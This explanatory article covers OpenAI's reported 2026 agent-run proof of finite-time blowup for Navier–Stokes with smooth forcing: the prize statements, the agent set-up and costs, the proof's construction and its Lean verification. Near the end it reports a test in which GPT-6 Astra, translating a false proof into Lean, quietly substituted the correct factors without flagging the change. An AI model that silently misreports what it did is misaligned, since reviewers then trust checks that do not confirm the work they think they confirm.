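# How OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 led to the Fields Medalists' declaration

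## The Navier–Stokes problem and what counted as solving it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and the question of whether their solutions can break down has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set AI agents (running copies of an AI model that use tools and exchange messages) to work on it on September 1, 2026, and that they had a proof on September 5. Late on September 7, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released results on closely related equations. OpenAI announced its proof on September 8. On September 11, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", against the AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks.

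### The equations

The equations go back to the nineteenth-century work of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and the flow of blood. They treat a fluid as a continuous medium, with a velocity at every point, and ignore the molecules. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the prize problem, wrote them out component by component for an incompressible fluid. In the shorter vector notation they are:

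∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The unknowns are u(x, t), the velocity of the fluid at position x and time t, and p(x, t), the pressure. The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid with its density set to 1. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two terms. The first, ∂u/∂t, is the change in the flow over time at a fixed position, and the second, (u · ∇)u, is the change due to the parcel moving to a position where the flow is different. The second term contains u twice, so doubling the velocity quadruples the term, and this causes most of the mathematical difficulty.

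The terms on the right are the forces. The number ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which is high for honey and low for water. The Laplacian ∆u measures how far the velocity at a point differs from the average around it, so the term ν∆u pulls the velocity of each parcel of fluid toward that of its neighbours. The pressure term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians call it the forcing, and they call a problem unforced when f is zero. The second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

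Solving the Navier–Stokes problem means proving something about all solutions, or about a single very badly behaved solution. It does not mean writing down a formula for u or computing u. Computers have found approximate solutions for decades, as the blog post *Navier-Stokes in the news* noted when the rumours began.

A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order, with no jumps or kinks. The kinetic energy of the flow is half the integral of |u|² over space. Fefferman accepts a solution in open space as physically reasonable only if u and p are smooth at all times and the energy stays below some fixed bound. Smoothness fails in a blowup, or singularity, where the flow is smooth until some finite time T but its speed grows without bound as T approaches. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so by then the description of the fluid as a continuous medium no longer applies. Blowup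 has little bearing on practice, and the day after OpenAI's announcement, Freiberger (2026) assured readers in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that planes would stay up and weather forecasts would still be meaningful.

Mathematicians had already ruled out blowup in several cases. Every smooth unforced flow stays smooth for at least a short time, whose length depends on its initial velocity. Such a flow stays smooth forever in two dimensions, and also in three if its initial velocity is small enough. The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow with a large initial velocity could blow up after that initial period.

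### What Leray proved in 1934

Jean Leray showed that solutions exist for all time if one defines "solution" less strictly. His definition comes from multiplying the equation by a smooth "test function" that vanishes outside a bounded region, integrating over space and time, and using integration by parts to move the derivatives from the velocity field u onto the test function. The resulting equation makes sense even if u is too rough to differentiate. A weak solution is a velocity field that satisfies this equation for every test function.

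Any smooth solution is also a weak one, so one plan was to prove that Leray's solution, which is known to exist, is smooth. As Fefferman recounts, the plan worked only in part. In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg, improving on work by Vladimir Scheffer, proved that for suitable weak solutions the set of singular points in space and time is too thin to contain a curve that runs forward in time. A singular point therefore cannot persist and drift with the fluid, even briefly. But the theorem does not rule out isolated singular points. Leray's work left open whether there are any, and whether given initial conditions lead to only one weak solution.

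### Why energy does not prevent blowup

The natural way to try to rule out blowup is to use conservation of energy. In an unforced flow, the energy at time T plus the energy lost to friction by then equals the energy at the start. The mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA has described this identity as essentially the only known bound on large flows over long times. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) also explained that scaling makes it too weak to rule out blowup.

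Take any unforced solution u(x, t) with pressure p(x, t), and pick a number λ greater than 1. Define a new flow by

u_λ(x, t) = λu(λx, λ²t), with pressure λ²p(λx, λ²t).

This is a copy of the old flow that is λ times smaller, moves λ times faster and evolves λ² times as quickly. It is also a solution, because each derivative in space brings out a factor of λ and each derivative in time a factor of λ², so every term of the equation is multiplied by λ³. The friction term grows exactly as fast as the term (u · ∇)u, so viscosity does not become stronger relative to that term as the flow shrinks.

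The copy, however, has 1/λ of the original energy, because speed squared rises by a factor of λ² while the volume the flow occupies falls by a factor of λ³.

If λ is 10, the copy is a tenth as wide and moves ten times as fast. Its speed squared is 100 times greater and its volume 1,000 times smaller, so it has a tenth of the original's energy. Now suppose that a flow could turn part of itself into such a copy in one second. Everything in the copy happens 100 times faster, so it would produce the next copy in 0.01 seconds, that one would produce another in 0.0001 seconds, and so on. The infinite sequence would finish in about 1.0101 seconds, and the speed would grow without bound. Each stage would need only a tenth of the energy of the stage before, so the energy identity does not rule this out.

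The calculation also doesn't show that a fluid can behave this way. The rescaled copies are separate solutions, and to prove blowup someone has to find a single flow that passes from one scale to the next. But the calculation does explain why nobody could prove that blowup is impossible. Two dimensions are different because speed squared rises by a factor of λ² while area falls by the same factor. The copy therefore has the same energy as the original, and concentrating the flow at smaller scales never takes less energy.

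To rule out blowup in three dimensions, one would want to bound a quantity that does not shrink under rescaling. The integral of |u|³ over space is an example, since the factor of λ³ from the speed cancels the one from the volume. A bound on this integral would be enough, but nobody had one that held for every flow. Grujić, a specialist in these equations, calls the distance between the bounds mathematicians have and the bounds they would need the "scaling gap".

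In 2014 Tao replaced (u · ∇)u with a carefully averaged version that satisfies the same energy identity and essentially all the same upper estimates, and constructed solutions of the altered equation that blow up. An argument for smoothness that used only the energy identity and those estimates would also apply to the altered equation, where smoothness fails. So a proof of smoothness would have needed some finer feature of the true equation.

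### Statements A, B, C and D

Fefferman asked for "a proof of one of the following four statements", to give solvers some leeway. All four concern three-dimensional flow with positive viscosity.

Two of them are set in open space, which extends forever in every direction. There the initial velocity must be smooth and divergence-free, and it must die away at large distances, along with all its derivatives, faster than any power of the distance. A force, where there is one, must be smooth and die away in the same manner in both distance and time. The other two are set in periodic space, where the flow repeats itself at every unit step along each axis, as if the fluid sat in a box and whatever left through one wall came back through the opposite one. Here the force need only die away in time. (An erratum adds that the pressure must repeat too.)

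- **A** (open space, no force): for every such initial velocity, with f identically zero, there is a solution that is smooth for all time and has bounded energy.
- **B** (periodic space, no force): for every smooth, divergence-free, periodic initial velocity, with f identically zero, there is a periodic solution that is smooth for all time.
- **C** (open space, force permitted): there are an initial velocity and a smooth force, both meeting the conditions above, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.
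- **D** (periodic space, force permitted): there are a periodic initial velocity and a smooth periodic force, again meeting the conditions, for which no smooth periodic solution exists for all time.

A proof of any one of the four statements, A to D, settles the prize problem. A proof of A or B has to cover every possible starting flow, while a single example is enough to prove C or D.

A and C could also both have been true, because A sets the force to zero and C lets the solver choose it. Every unforced fluid might have stayed smooth while some fluid broke down under a well-chosen force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest, which left the unforced question open. On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved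 blowup with no force.

C is hard to prove even though the force can be chosen, because the force has to be smooth at every moment, including the moment of blowup. Any incompressible flow that speeds up to infinity will satisfy the first equation if f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it, but that f will normally become infinite together with the flow. The difficulty is finding a flow for which the terms that become infinite cancel one another closely enough to leave a smooth force.

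On September 7, before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that mathematicians had widely come to expect blowup with a smooth force, and probably also without one.

### The prize and its conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and set aside $1 million for each. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

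The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which date from September 2018, require more than a correct proof. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must normally have published the solution, and at least two years must then pass, during which the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute judges that it has been accepted and merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and makes its decision based on their report. A resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in either direction goes through this process. No prize for OpenAI's proof could therefore come before September 2028.

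The institute accepts no submissions for the prize, and OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. The institute also has a rule about credit, which later became the subject of a quarrel. It pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it may name those people in the citation or recommend them for a share of the award.

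The Clay Mathematics Institute has kept to this procedure. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated September 11, it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried". By December 4, after another AI-generated proof, this time of the Riemann hypothesis, it conceded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the rules come from a time when computer checking of proofs was far less developed. It still held to their underlying principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

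### What a Lean check guarantees

Computer checking is relevant to the first of those principles. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A computer then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof along with the written one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" correctness.

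The "all but" is there because the computer checks the theorem as someone typed it. A person still has to confirm that the typed statement means what mathematicians intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described this as the crucial step left to humans. If a formal version of statement C omitted the condition that f be smooth, the leftover-force trick would be enough to prove it. Lean would accept that proof, but it would not establish the intended statement. Checking for such errors takes much less work than refereeing, because a reader has to examine only the final statement and the definitions it rests on, while Lean checks the proof.

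But a reader who does only that learns that the theorem is true and very little about why. Tao had raised this objection in his September 7 post, before OpenAI announced anything. He argued that solving such problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that without understanding, even Navier–Stokes matters far less to mathematics than the popular media suggest.

### The Fields Medal

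Four days later Tao was among the 25 signers of the declaration, all Fields Medalists. The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to at most four mathematicians under 40. Journalists often call it the Nobel Prize of mathematics, as Howlett did in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes the text with each signer's medal year, from 1978 for Pierre Deligne to 2026 for Yu Deng. Deng had received the medal in Philadelphia on July 23 for work in partial differential equations, the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem.

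## How OpenAI's agents found the proof in 88 hours

OpenAI launched the run on Tuesday, September 1, 2026, and its agents had a proof by Saturday, September 5. OpenAI gave the fullest account in its announcement of September 8, describing the set-up, the changes it made during the run and how much work the agents did.

### The launch

The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI had been training since August 28. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released to the public at about the same time. AI companies now train such models partly by trial and error. As Metz explained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, a model works through thousands of maths problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. Mathematics suits this kind of training because right and wrong are easy to define. After four days,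 OpenAI saved a copy of the model and put it to work while the training continued.

A rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems prompted the launch. OpenAI tried its model on all six still open and on a few other problems it considered important. The training began on August 28, which Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) mistakenly gave as the day the company deployed 10,000 agents.

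Each agent could run code and read from a stored copy of the internet, which let it look up published research without a live connection. OpenAI said that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, as it does whenever it evaluates its most advanced models.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could exchange messages only within their group. Separate groups are less likely to all follow the same early idea into a dead end, but a useful discovery stays in the group that made it. OpenAI had to find a way around this later in the run.

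For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave some groups statements A and B, which assert smoothness, and other groups statements C and D, which assert a breakdown. The company therefore did not have to guess whether the answer would be smoothness or breakdown.

### The Euler result and the change of plan

OpenAI also set its agents some problems that it expected to be easier, including the blowup question for the frictionless Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force. The result surprised the company. The Next Web mistakenly credited it to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had proved blowup for Euler with a smooth force.

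Blowup for Euler does not by itself give blowup for Navier–Stokes. Suppose that u is an unforced Euler flow that blows up, and put it into the Navier–Stokes equation. The acceleration and pressure terms cancel, which leaves only the friction term, so the flow satisfies the equation if the force is

f = −ν∆u.

But ∆u grows without bound as the flow blows up, and the force grows with it, which statement C does not allow. The agents still had to find a flow in which the friction term also cancels almost entirely.

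OpenAI's researchers nevertheless concluded from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and added the Euler solution to those agents' prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched the agents to it.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review each group's findings and collect the most useful insights, which they passed on in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, told Metz that the staff acted like "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

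The proof arrived about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents on any of the problems. The Euler agents needed about 50 of those hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes that followed their result lasted at most about 38 hours, and less if they started after the launch. Some groups had been working on Navier–Stokes since the launch, but without the Euler solution or the agents that OpenAI later moved over. Quanta Magazine's account reads as if the 88 hours began after the Euler result, which would make the concentrated work much longer than it was.

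Counting back 88 hours from Saturday puts the launch between 8 a.m. and midnight on Tuesday. The Euler result then came on Thursday, September 3, at the earliest, and the proof by about 4 p.m. on Saturday. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told a press briefing that the proof was developed over the weekend, but on OpenAI's timetable only the last hours of the search fell on the weekend.

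After the stronger model found the proof, GPT-6 Astra, a weaker, public model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it, finishing on September 6. Together with the 88 hours spent finding the proof, the whole effort took about 105 hours.

### How much work the agents did

OpenAI gave one set of figures for Navier–Stokes and another for all the problems together. Both count output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes, which are on average a little shorter than a word, and exclude the text that the agents read. The last row of the table gives the cost at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens.

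| | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |
| Price of those tokens | $6.5 million | $15 million |

More than half of the tokens therefore went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some were used for the Euler result, but the announcement included no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems. OpenAI took agents off those five partway through, so the problems did not get a full trial.

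The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and written 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. That is a normal speed for a large model writing continuously, so the figures are at least consistent. Each agent would have written about 48,000 tokens per message sent, so most of the writing was probably its own reasoning and code.

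These averages assume a constant 10,000 agents, but the number almost certainly varied. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes during the run, so there were probably fewer at the start, and each would have written faster. If 10,000 agents had written all 130 billion tokens in the last 38 hours, each would have written about 95 tokens a second. But the totals seem to cover every group that worked on Navier–Stokes, including those trying to prove A and B. If so, more than 10,000 agents shared the work at times, and each wrote less.

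In its longer announcement, OpenAI gives the figure of around 10,000 agents only for the group that found the proof, and does not say when the group reached that size. The Next Web reported that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem from September 1 to September 5, an understandable mistake because OpenAI (2026) had itself summarized the run on X as "88 hours, using around 10,000 coordinating AI agents".

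At about 1,000 tokens a page, the 166-page proof is about 166,000 tokens long, or one token for every 800,000 the agents wrote.

### What the run cost

OpenAI has not published an exact cost, but it spent more than the prize is worth. Its executives said on a press call that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it was "several million dollars".

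The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published an outside estimate of the cost on his blog on the day of the announcement. He multiplied the 300 billion tokens for all the problems by GPT-6 Astra's public price and got $15 million. The same calculation for Navier–Stokes alone gives $6.5 million, which agrees well with Bubeck's "several million". The agreement may be partly luck. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than the public price, but the internal model may cost more to run than Astra, and the calculation leaves out the cost of everything the agents read, including one another's messages.

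AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours* carried a much higher figure, from a headline in the newsletter AINews that put the cost of the 130 billion tokens at more than $40 million without explaining how. That is over $300 per million tokens, six times Astra's public price. The internal model may be that expensive, but Bubeck's figure makes it unlikely, and his is better evidence because he works for OpenAI, which paid for the tokens.

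The Next Web concluded that only organisations able to spend on this scale will be able to reproduce such results. That seems right for Navier–Stokes in September 2026, but the Euler run is a reason to doubt that it holds in general. A hundred agents working for 50 hours at 41 tokens a second would write about 740 million tokens, which would cost around $37,000 at Astra's price. This rough estimate again leaves out the cost of reading, but if it is within a factor of five, OpenAI's agents settled a famous open problem for a sum that many research grants could cover. A university could not have bought access to the model that week at any price. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, told Metz that the Navier–Stokes run was a "very expensive process", but that the cost of running AI tends to fall as companies become more efficient.

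### How much people steered the run

Accounts differed on how independently the agents worked. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that they worked "largely autonomously" for 88 hours, while Quanta Magazine described them as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a post on noze's company blog, listed the decisions people made about how to frame the problems and where to put the agents.

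People chose the problems and decided which groups would try to prove smoothness and which would look for a breakdown. They also added the easier problems, without which there would have been no Euler result to build on. That result led them to judge Navier–Stokes the best target, and they moved agents there from problems where they might have worked for weeks without success. They also decided when to pool the groups' findings and sent the follow-up prompts.

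The head of a large laboratory does much the same when choosing questions, moving staff to whatever is going well, and telling one team what another has found. This takes judgment, and in mathematics choosing a good easier problem can be a large part of solving a hard one. But OpenAI reports no mathematical idea that a person contributed. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and Codex, itself an AI system, consolidated them. If OpenAI's account is complete, the agents found the mathematics, and people decided where the agents should look and for how long.

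The pooling is the hardest step to classify. OpenAI must have gathered a great many findings from the groups, most of them useless. Picking out the ones that mattered took mathematical judgment, and a prompt telling thousands of agents to take one partial result seriously could save them days. Codex may have made nearly all of those choices, or OpenAI's mathematicians may have looked over its summaries and decided which to send on. Roberts used the bumble bee to describe "our role", which suggests that the staff took some part. Tao and others also pointed out to Metz that mathematicians still help AI systems with such problems.

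It is also unclear how much the steering helped. OpenAI described a single run, with no comparison run in which the groups worked without the Euler solution or one another's findings. The agents on C and D might have found the proof anyway, a few days later. The size of the final group doesn't settle the question either, because the agents became more numerous, better informed and more capable during the same few days, and any of these changes could have been decisive.

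The prompts would answer some of these questions. OpenAI said it offered to show all the prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge when it contacted them before the announcement. On September 8 it released the proof and its Lean files to the public, but not the prompts, and the Lean files don't show which ideas the agents had on their own and which came from a prompt.

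## How the 166-page proof works and how it was checked

The written proof constructs one particular flow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* opens with the theorem that for every viscosity ν > 0, there is a smooth force that drives a fluid from rest at t = 0 to unbounded speed as t approaches 1. The force is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded time interval. Before t = 1, the flow is smooth and stays inside a fixed bounded region, and its kinetic energy never exceeds a fixed bound.

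It is enough to prove this for ν = 1. If u, p and f are the velocity, pressure and force in that case, then √ν u(x/√ν, t), ν p(x/√ν, t) and √ν f(x/√ν, t) satisfy the equations with viscosity ν, because the rescaling multiplies every term by √ν. The rescaled flow blows up at the same time.

Proving Statement C requires showing that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. Constructing one flow that blows up is not quite enough, because another flow starting from rest under the same force might conceivably stay smooth. OpenAI rules this out with a uniqueness lemma, which shows that any smooth solution with bounded energy, the same force and the same start must coincide with the constructed flow up to t = 1, and so blows up too. Statement D follows because a flow confined to a bounded region can be repeated periodically through space.

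### The remainder

OpenAI takes the force to be whatever is left over when the flow is put into the equations. With ν = 1, this remainder is

R(u, p) = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ∆u + ∇p,

and the force is f = R(u, p). The terms on the right become infinite as t approaches 1, so they have to cancel closely enough for their sum and all its derivatives to extend smoothly past that moment.

OpenAI first builds a background flow in which most of the cancellation already happens. This flow has a spinning core, a calm exterior, and a ring-shaped zone between them, the annulus, where the cancellation fails. OpenAI then adds small waves in the annulus to repair the failure, and a long series of corrections to fix the errors the waves leave behind.

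### The core and its energy

The singularity forms at a single point on a vertical axis. Near that point, fluid spirals in toward the axis and flows out along it, upward and downward. Fluid tends to spin faster as it moves inward, like a skater pulling in their arms, because without friction its angular momentum (distance from the axis times speed around it) would stay constant. Friction carries some angular momentum back out, but the inflow keeps bringing more. The inflow can continue because fluid leaves along the axis.

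The time left before the blowup is τ = 1 − t. Up to constant factors, the core has radius τ^(1/2) and length τ^(1/2−h), and its speeds around and along the axis are τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The speed toward the axis grows no faster than τ^(−1/2).

If h were zero, the core would shrink equally in all directions and exactly reproduce the rescaling λu(λx, λ²t), with λ = τ^(−1/2). Lei and Ren (2026) recall in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that mathematicians had already ruled out exact copies of this kind for unforced flows under natural conditions. A positive h also helps with the estimates because it makes friction along the axis weaker than friction across it by a factor of τ^(2h), which tends to zero. OpenAI computes the background as a series in powers of that factor.

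The energy estimate takes three lines. The volume of the core is its radius squared times its length, and its energy is roughly the volume times the speed squared:

volume ≈ τ · τ^(1/2−h) = τ^(3/2−h)

speed² ≈ τ^(−1−2h)

energy ≈ τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

The exponent 1/2 − 3h is positive when h is below 1/6, so the energy of the core tends to zero while its speed tends to infinity. The table gives values for h = 0.005 and τ = 10⁻⁶, a millionth of a time unit before the blowup. It sets every quantity to 1 at τ = 1 and omits constant factors.

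| Quantity | Power of τ | Value at τ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Length | 0.495 | 0.00107 |
| Speed | −0.505 | 1,070 |
| Volume | 1.495 | 0.00000000107 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.0012, or 0.12% |

An exact rescaled copy, with h = 0, would be 1,000 times faster and have 0.1% of the energy, so the core stays very close to the pattern for which energy can't be used to rule out blowup.

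Friction could still be a problem, because the core loses energy to friction faster as it shrinks. This rate is roughly the core's volume times (speed/radius)², or τ^(−1/2−3h). It becomes infinite, but the total energy lost is its integral over time, which is finite because the exponent is greater than −1.

OpenAI compared the core to spaghetti in its announcement because it becomes ever longer relative to its width. That is true in the limit, but the change is extremely slow. The ratio of length to radius grows like τ^(−h), with h = 0.005, so the core is only 7% more slender at τ = 10⁻⁶ than at the start, and ten times more slender at τ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. The manuscript's drawing exaggerates the difference, as acknowledged in its caption.

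### The stress in the annulus

Far from the axis, the fluid moves only in circles, more slowly at greater distances, and friction gradually spreads the rotation. This exterior flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations exactly without any force, and it stays smooth at any fixed distance from the axis up to and including t = 1. OpenAI can therefore fade the whole flow out to zero at some distance from the singular point, adding only a smooth force.

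The core also satisfies the equations, apart from small terms that the series in τ^(2h) accounts for. The background doesn't satisfy them in the annulus that joins the core to the exterior. It would need an outside force there that grows like τ^(−3/2−h), which the theorem doesn't allow. In the same example, that force would grow about a billionfold by τ = 10⁻⁶.

OpenAI rewrites this missing force as the effect of a stress, meaning a flow of momentum outward or inward across cylinders around the axis. Wherever more momentum enters a thin ring of fluid than leaves it, the ring is pushed. The stress has two components, one for momentum around the axis and one for momentum along it, and both must be zero at the inner and outer edges of the annulus. Otherwise the repair would extend into the core and the exterior.

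To arrange this, OpenAI tracks five integrals, taken outward from the axis, that determine the pressure, the radial velocity and the stress. When it alters the velocity in one part of the background, it adds small bumps elsewhere to restore all five, so the flow farther out does not change. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) say they took two ideas from OpenAI, this one and its method of matching the stress with waves.

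### How waves cancel the stress

The waves, which OpenAI calls pulses, are short bursts of rapidly oscillating velocity. Each forms a ring around the axis and covers only a small range of radius, height and time. Suppose one pulse has velocity a cos φ away from the axis and b cos φ around it, where the phase φ runs through many full cycles around the ring. Both velocities average to zero around the ring, but their product, ab cos² φ, averages to ab/2.

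The product matters because it measures how much rotational momentum the wave carries outward. Fluid moving outward spins slightly faster than its surroundings and carries extra momentum with it, while fluid moving inward spins slightly slower and brings less momentum than average, so both contribute to a net outward transfer. This effect comes from the term (u · ∇)u in the equations, which is also the term that makes the problem hard. Here it lets the fluid's own motion supply the missing force.

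The waves also take their energy from the background. An outside force starts each wave at an exponentially small size. If the rotation falls off steeply enough with distance from the axis, a bit of fluid that spins too fast for its position moves outward, where it is even faster relative to its surroundings, and the wave grows exponentially. But the background also shears the wave, because fluid at different radii moves at different speeds. This squeezes the crests closer together until friction, which acts most strongly on short waves, damps the wave faster than it grows. Each wave therefore grows and decays on its own, and OpenAI cuts it off at both ends, where it is almost zero.

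If the core's flow were a perfect mirror image above and below the middle plane, both sources of growth would fail at that plane. OpenAI gives the axial flow a small upward bias, so the two fail in different layers.

There is a restriction on what waves can do. Doubling the amplitude of a wave quadruples its momentum flux, and reversing its sign changes nothing, so a wave can contribute its own direction of flux only in positive amounts. OpenAI uses two families of waves with different directions v₁ and v₂, and needs

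T = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ with c₁ and c₂ positive

at every point where the stress T is not zero. As an invented example, take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1). The stress (3, 2) is possible, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2. The stress (1, 2) would need c₁ = −1, the square of no real amplitude. The stresses that waves can supply thus form a wedge, or cone, between the two directions.

So the background has to produce a stress inside the cone throughout the annulus, but the cone depends on the background. OpenAI solves this by adding a ripple to the velocity profile, with height about 1/N and frequency about N, where N is large. This ripple barely changes the velocity but changes its slope considerably, and the slope controls how waves grow and where the cone points. The cone is central to the second part of Lei and Ren's exposition, which covers the waves.

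The waves are weaker than the background flow by a factor of τ^(h/2). With h = 0.005 and τ = 10⁻⁶, that factor is still 0.97, so the waves are again small only in the limit as τ → 0. This is enough because OpenAI needs the construction only near the singular point. The fluid stays at rest for at least the first half of the time, and OpenAI can start the motion as late as necessary.

### The repeated corrections

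The waves cancel the stress only on average and only to leading order. Adding a wave w with pressure π to a flow u changes the remainder by exactly

∂w/∂t + (u · ∇)w + (w · ∇)u − ∆w + ∇π + (w · ∇)w.

The last term contains the average OpenAI wants, but also unwanted oscillating parts, and the other terms don't cancel perfectly.

OpenAI removes these errors in a cycle of four operations. It adds new waves to counter the oscillating errors, adjusts the amplitudes of the original waves to fix the average stress, corrects the part of the flow that is the same all the way around the axis, and restores the integrals. The adjustments can be positive or negative, because a small change to an existing wave alters its flux in proportion to the change. OpenAI recomputes the whole remainder after each operation, so it carries every new error into the next step.

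Each cycle improves the remainder by a factor of q^(h/10), where q measures how close a point in space and time is to the singularity (in the core it is about the size of τ). With h = 0.005, it takes 2,000 cycles to gain one full power of q. But each derivative of the remainder loses a fixed power of q, however many cycles came before, so enough cycles will outweigh any given number of derivatives.

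OpenAI then adds up infinitely many corrections. Each one applies only within a certain distance of the singularity, and that distance shrinks from one correction to the next. The sum converges at any point before the blowup because only finitely many corrections are active there. The final remainder and all its derivatives tend to zero faster than every power of q. The function e^(−1/x) behaves the same way as x falls to zero. It is already below 10⁻⁴³ at x = 0.01, and it joins smoothly onto zero.

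The force therefore falls to zero at the point where the speed becomes infinite. But it doesn't vanish around that point, and Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that it cannot in a construction of this type.

### What the Lean files establish

The Lean code that OpenAI released as *NavierStokesAndEuler* covers statements C and D for every positive viscosity, as well as the unforced Euler result. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, counted 616,000 lines, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Navier–Stokes certificate at about 230,000. The Euler proof may explain part of the difference.

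*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025), posted on the Lean community's forum a year earlier, lists the customary checks for large AI-written proofs. The code must compile, it may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program should recheck the finished proof. OpenAI included instructions for such a program, Lean's *Comparator*, which can also run the proof through a second checker written in a different programming language.

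Rute also listed what these checks leave open, above all whether the formal statement is the right one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) counted that question as part of an independent review that was still incomplete in September. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentioned a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The closest published objection concerns a different question. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) deny that the Lean code verifies the 166-page proof, writing that it "merely tells us that the theorem is correct".

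Their reason is that Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and the code compiled. A reader who took the compiled code as confirmation of the written proof would have accepted a wrong proof of a true statement.

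In OpenAI's proof, they documented two places where the Lean code departs from the paper. They found both with the help of the same model and traced them through the code by hand. One is in a step of the correction cycle that undoes a derivative along a fixed direction. The paper bounds m derivatives of the result by m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs m + 5.

The written bound is correct. The input can be split into waves with whole-number frequencies k in two dimensions. Undoing the derivative multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|^m. If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like |k|^(−m−4), which leaves terms of size |k|^(−3). The number of frequencies of size about n is proportional to n, so the total behaves like the sum of n · n^(−3) = 1/n², which is finite.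 The Lean version is weaker than the true estimate, but this is harmless because the correction cycle can absorb any fixed loss of derivatives.

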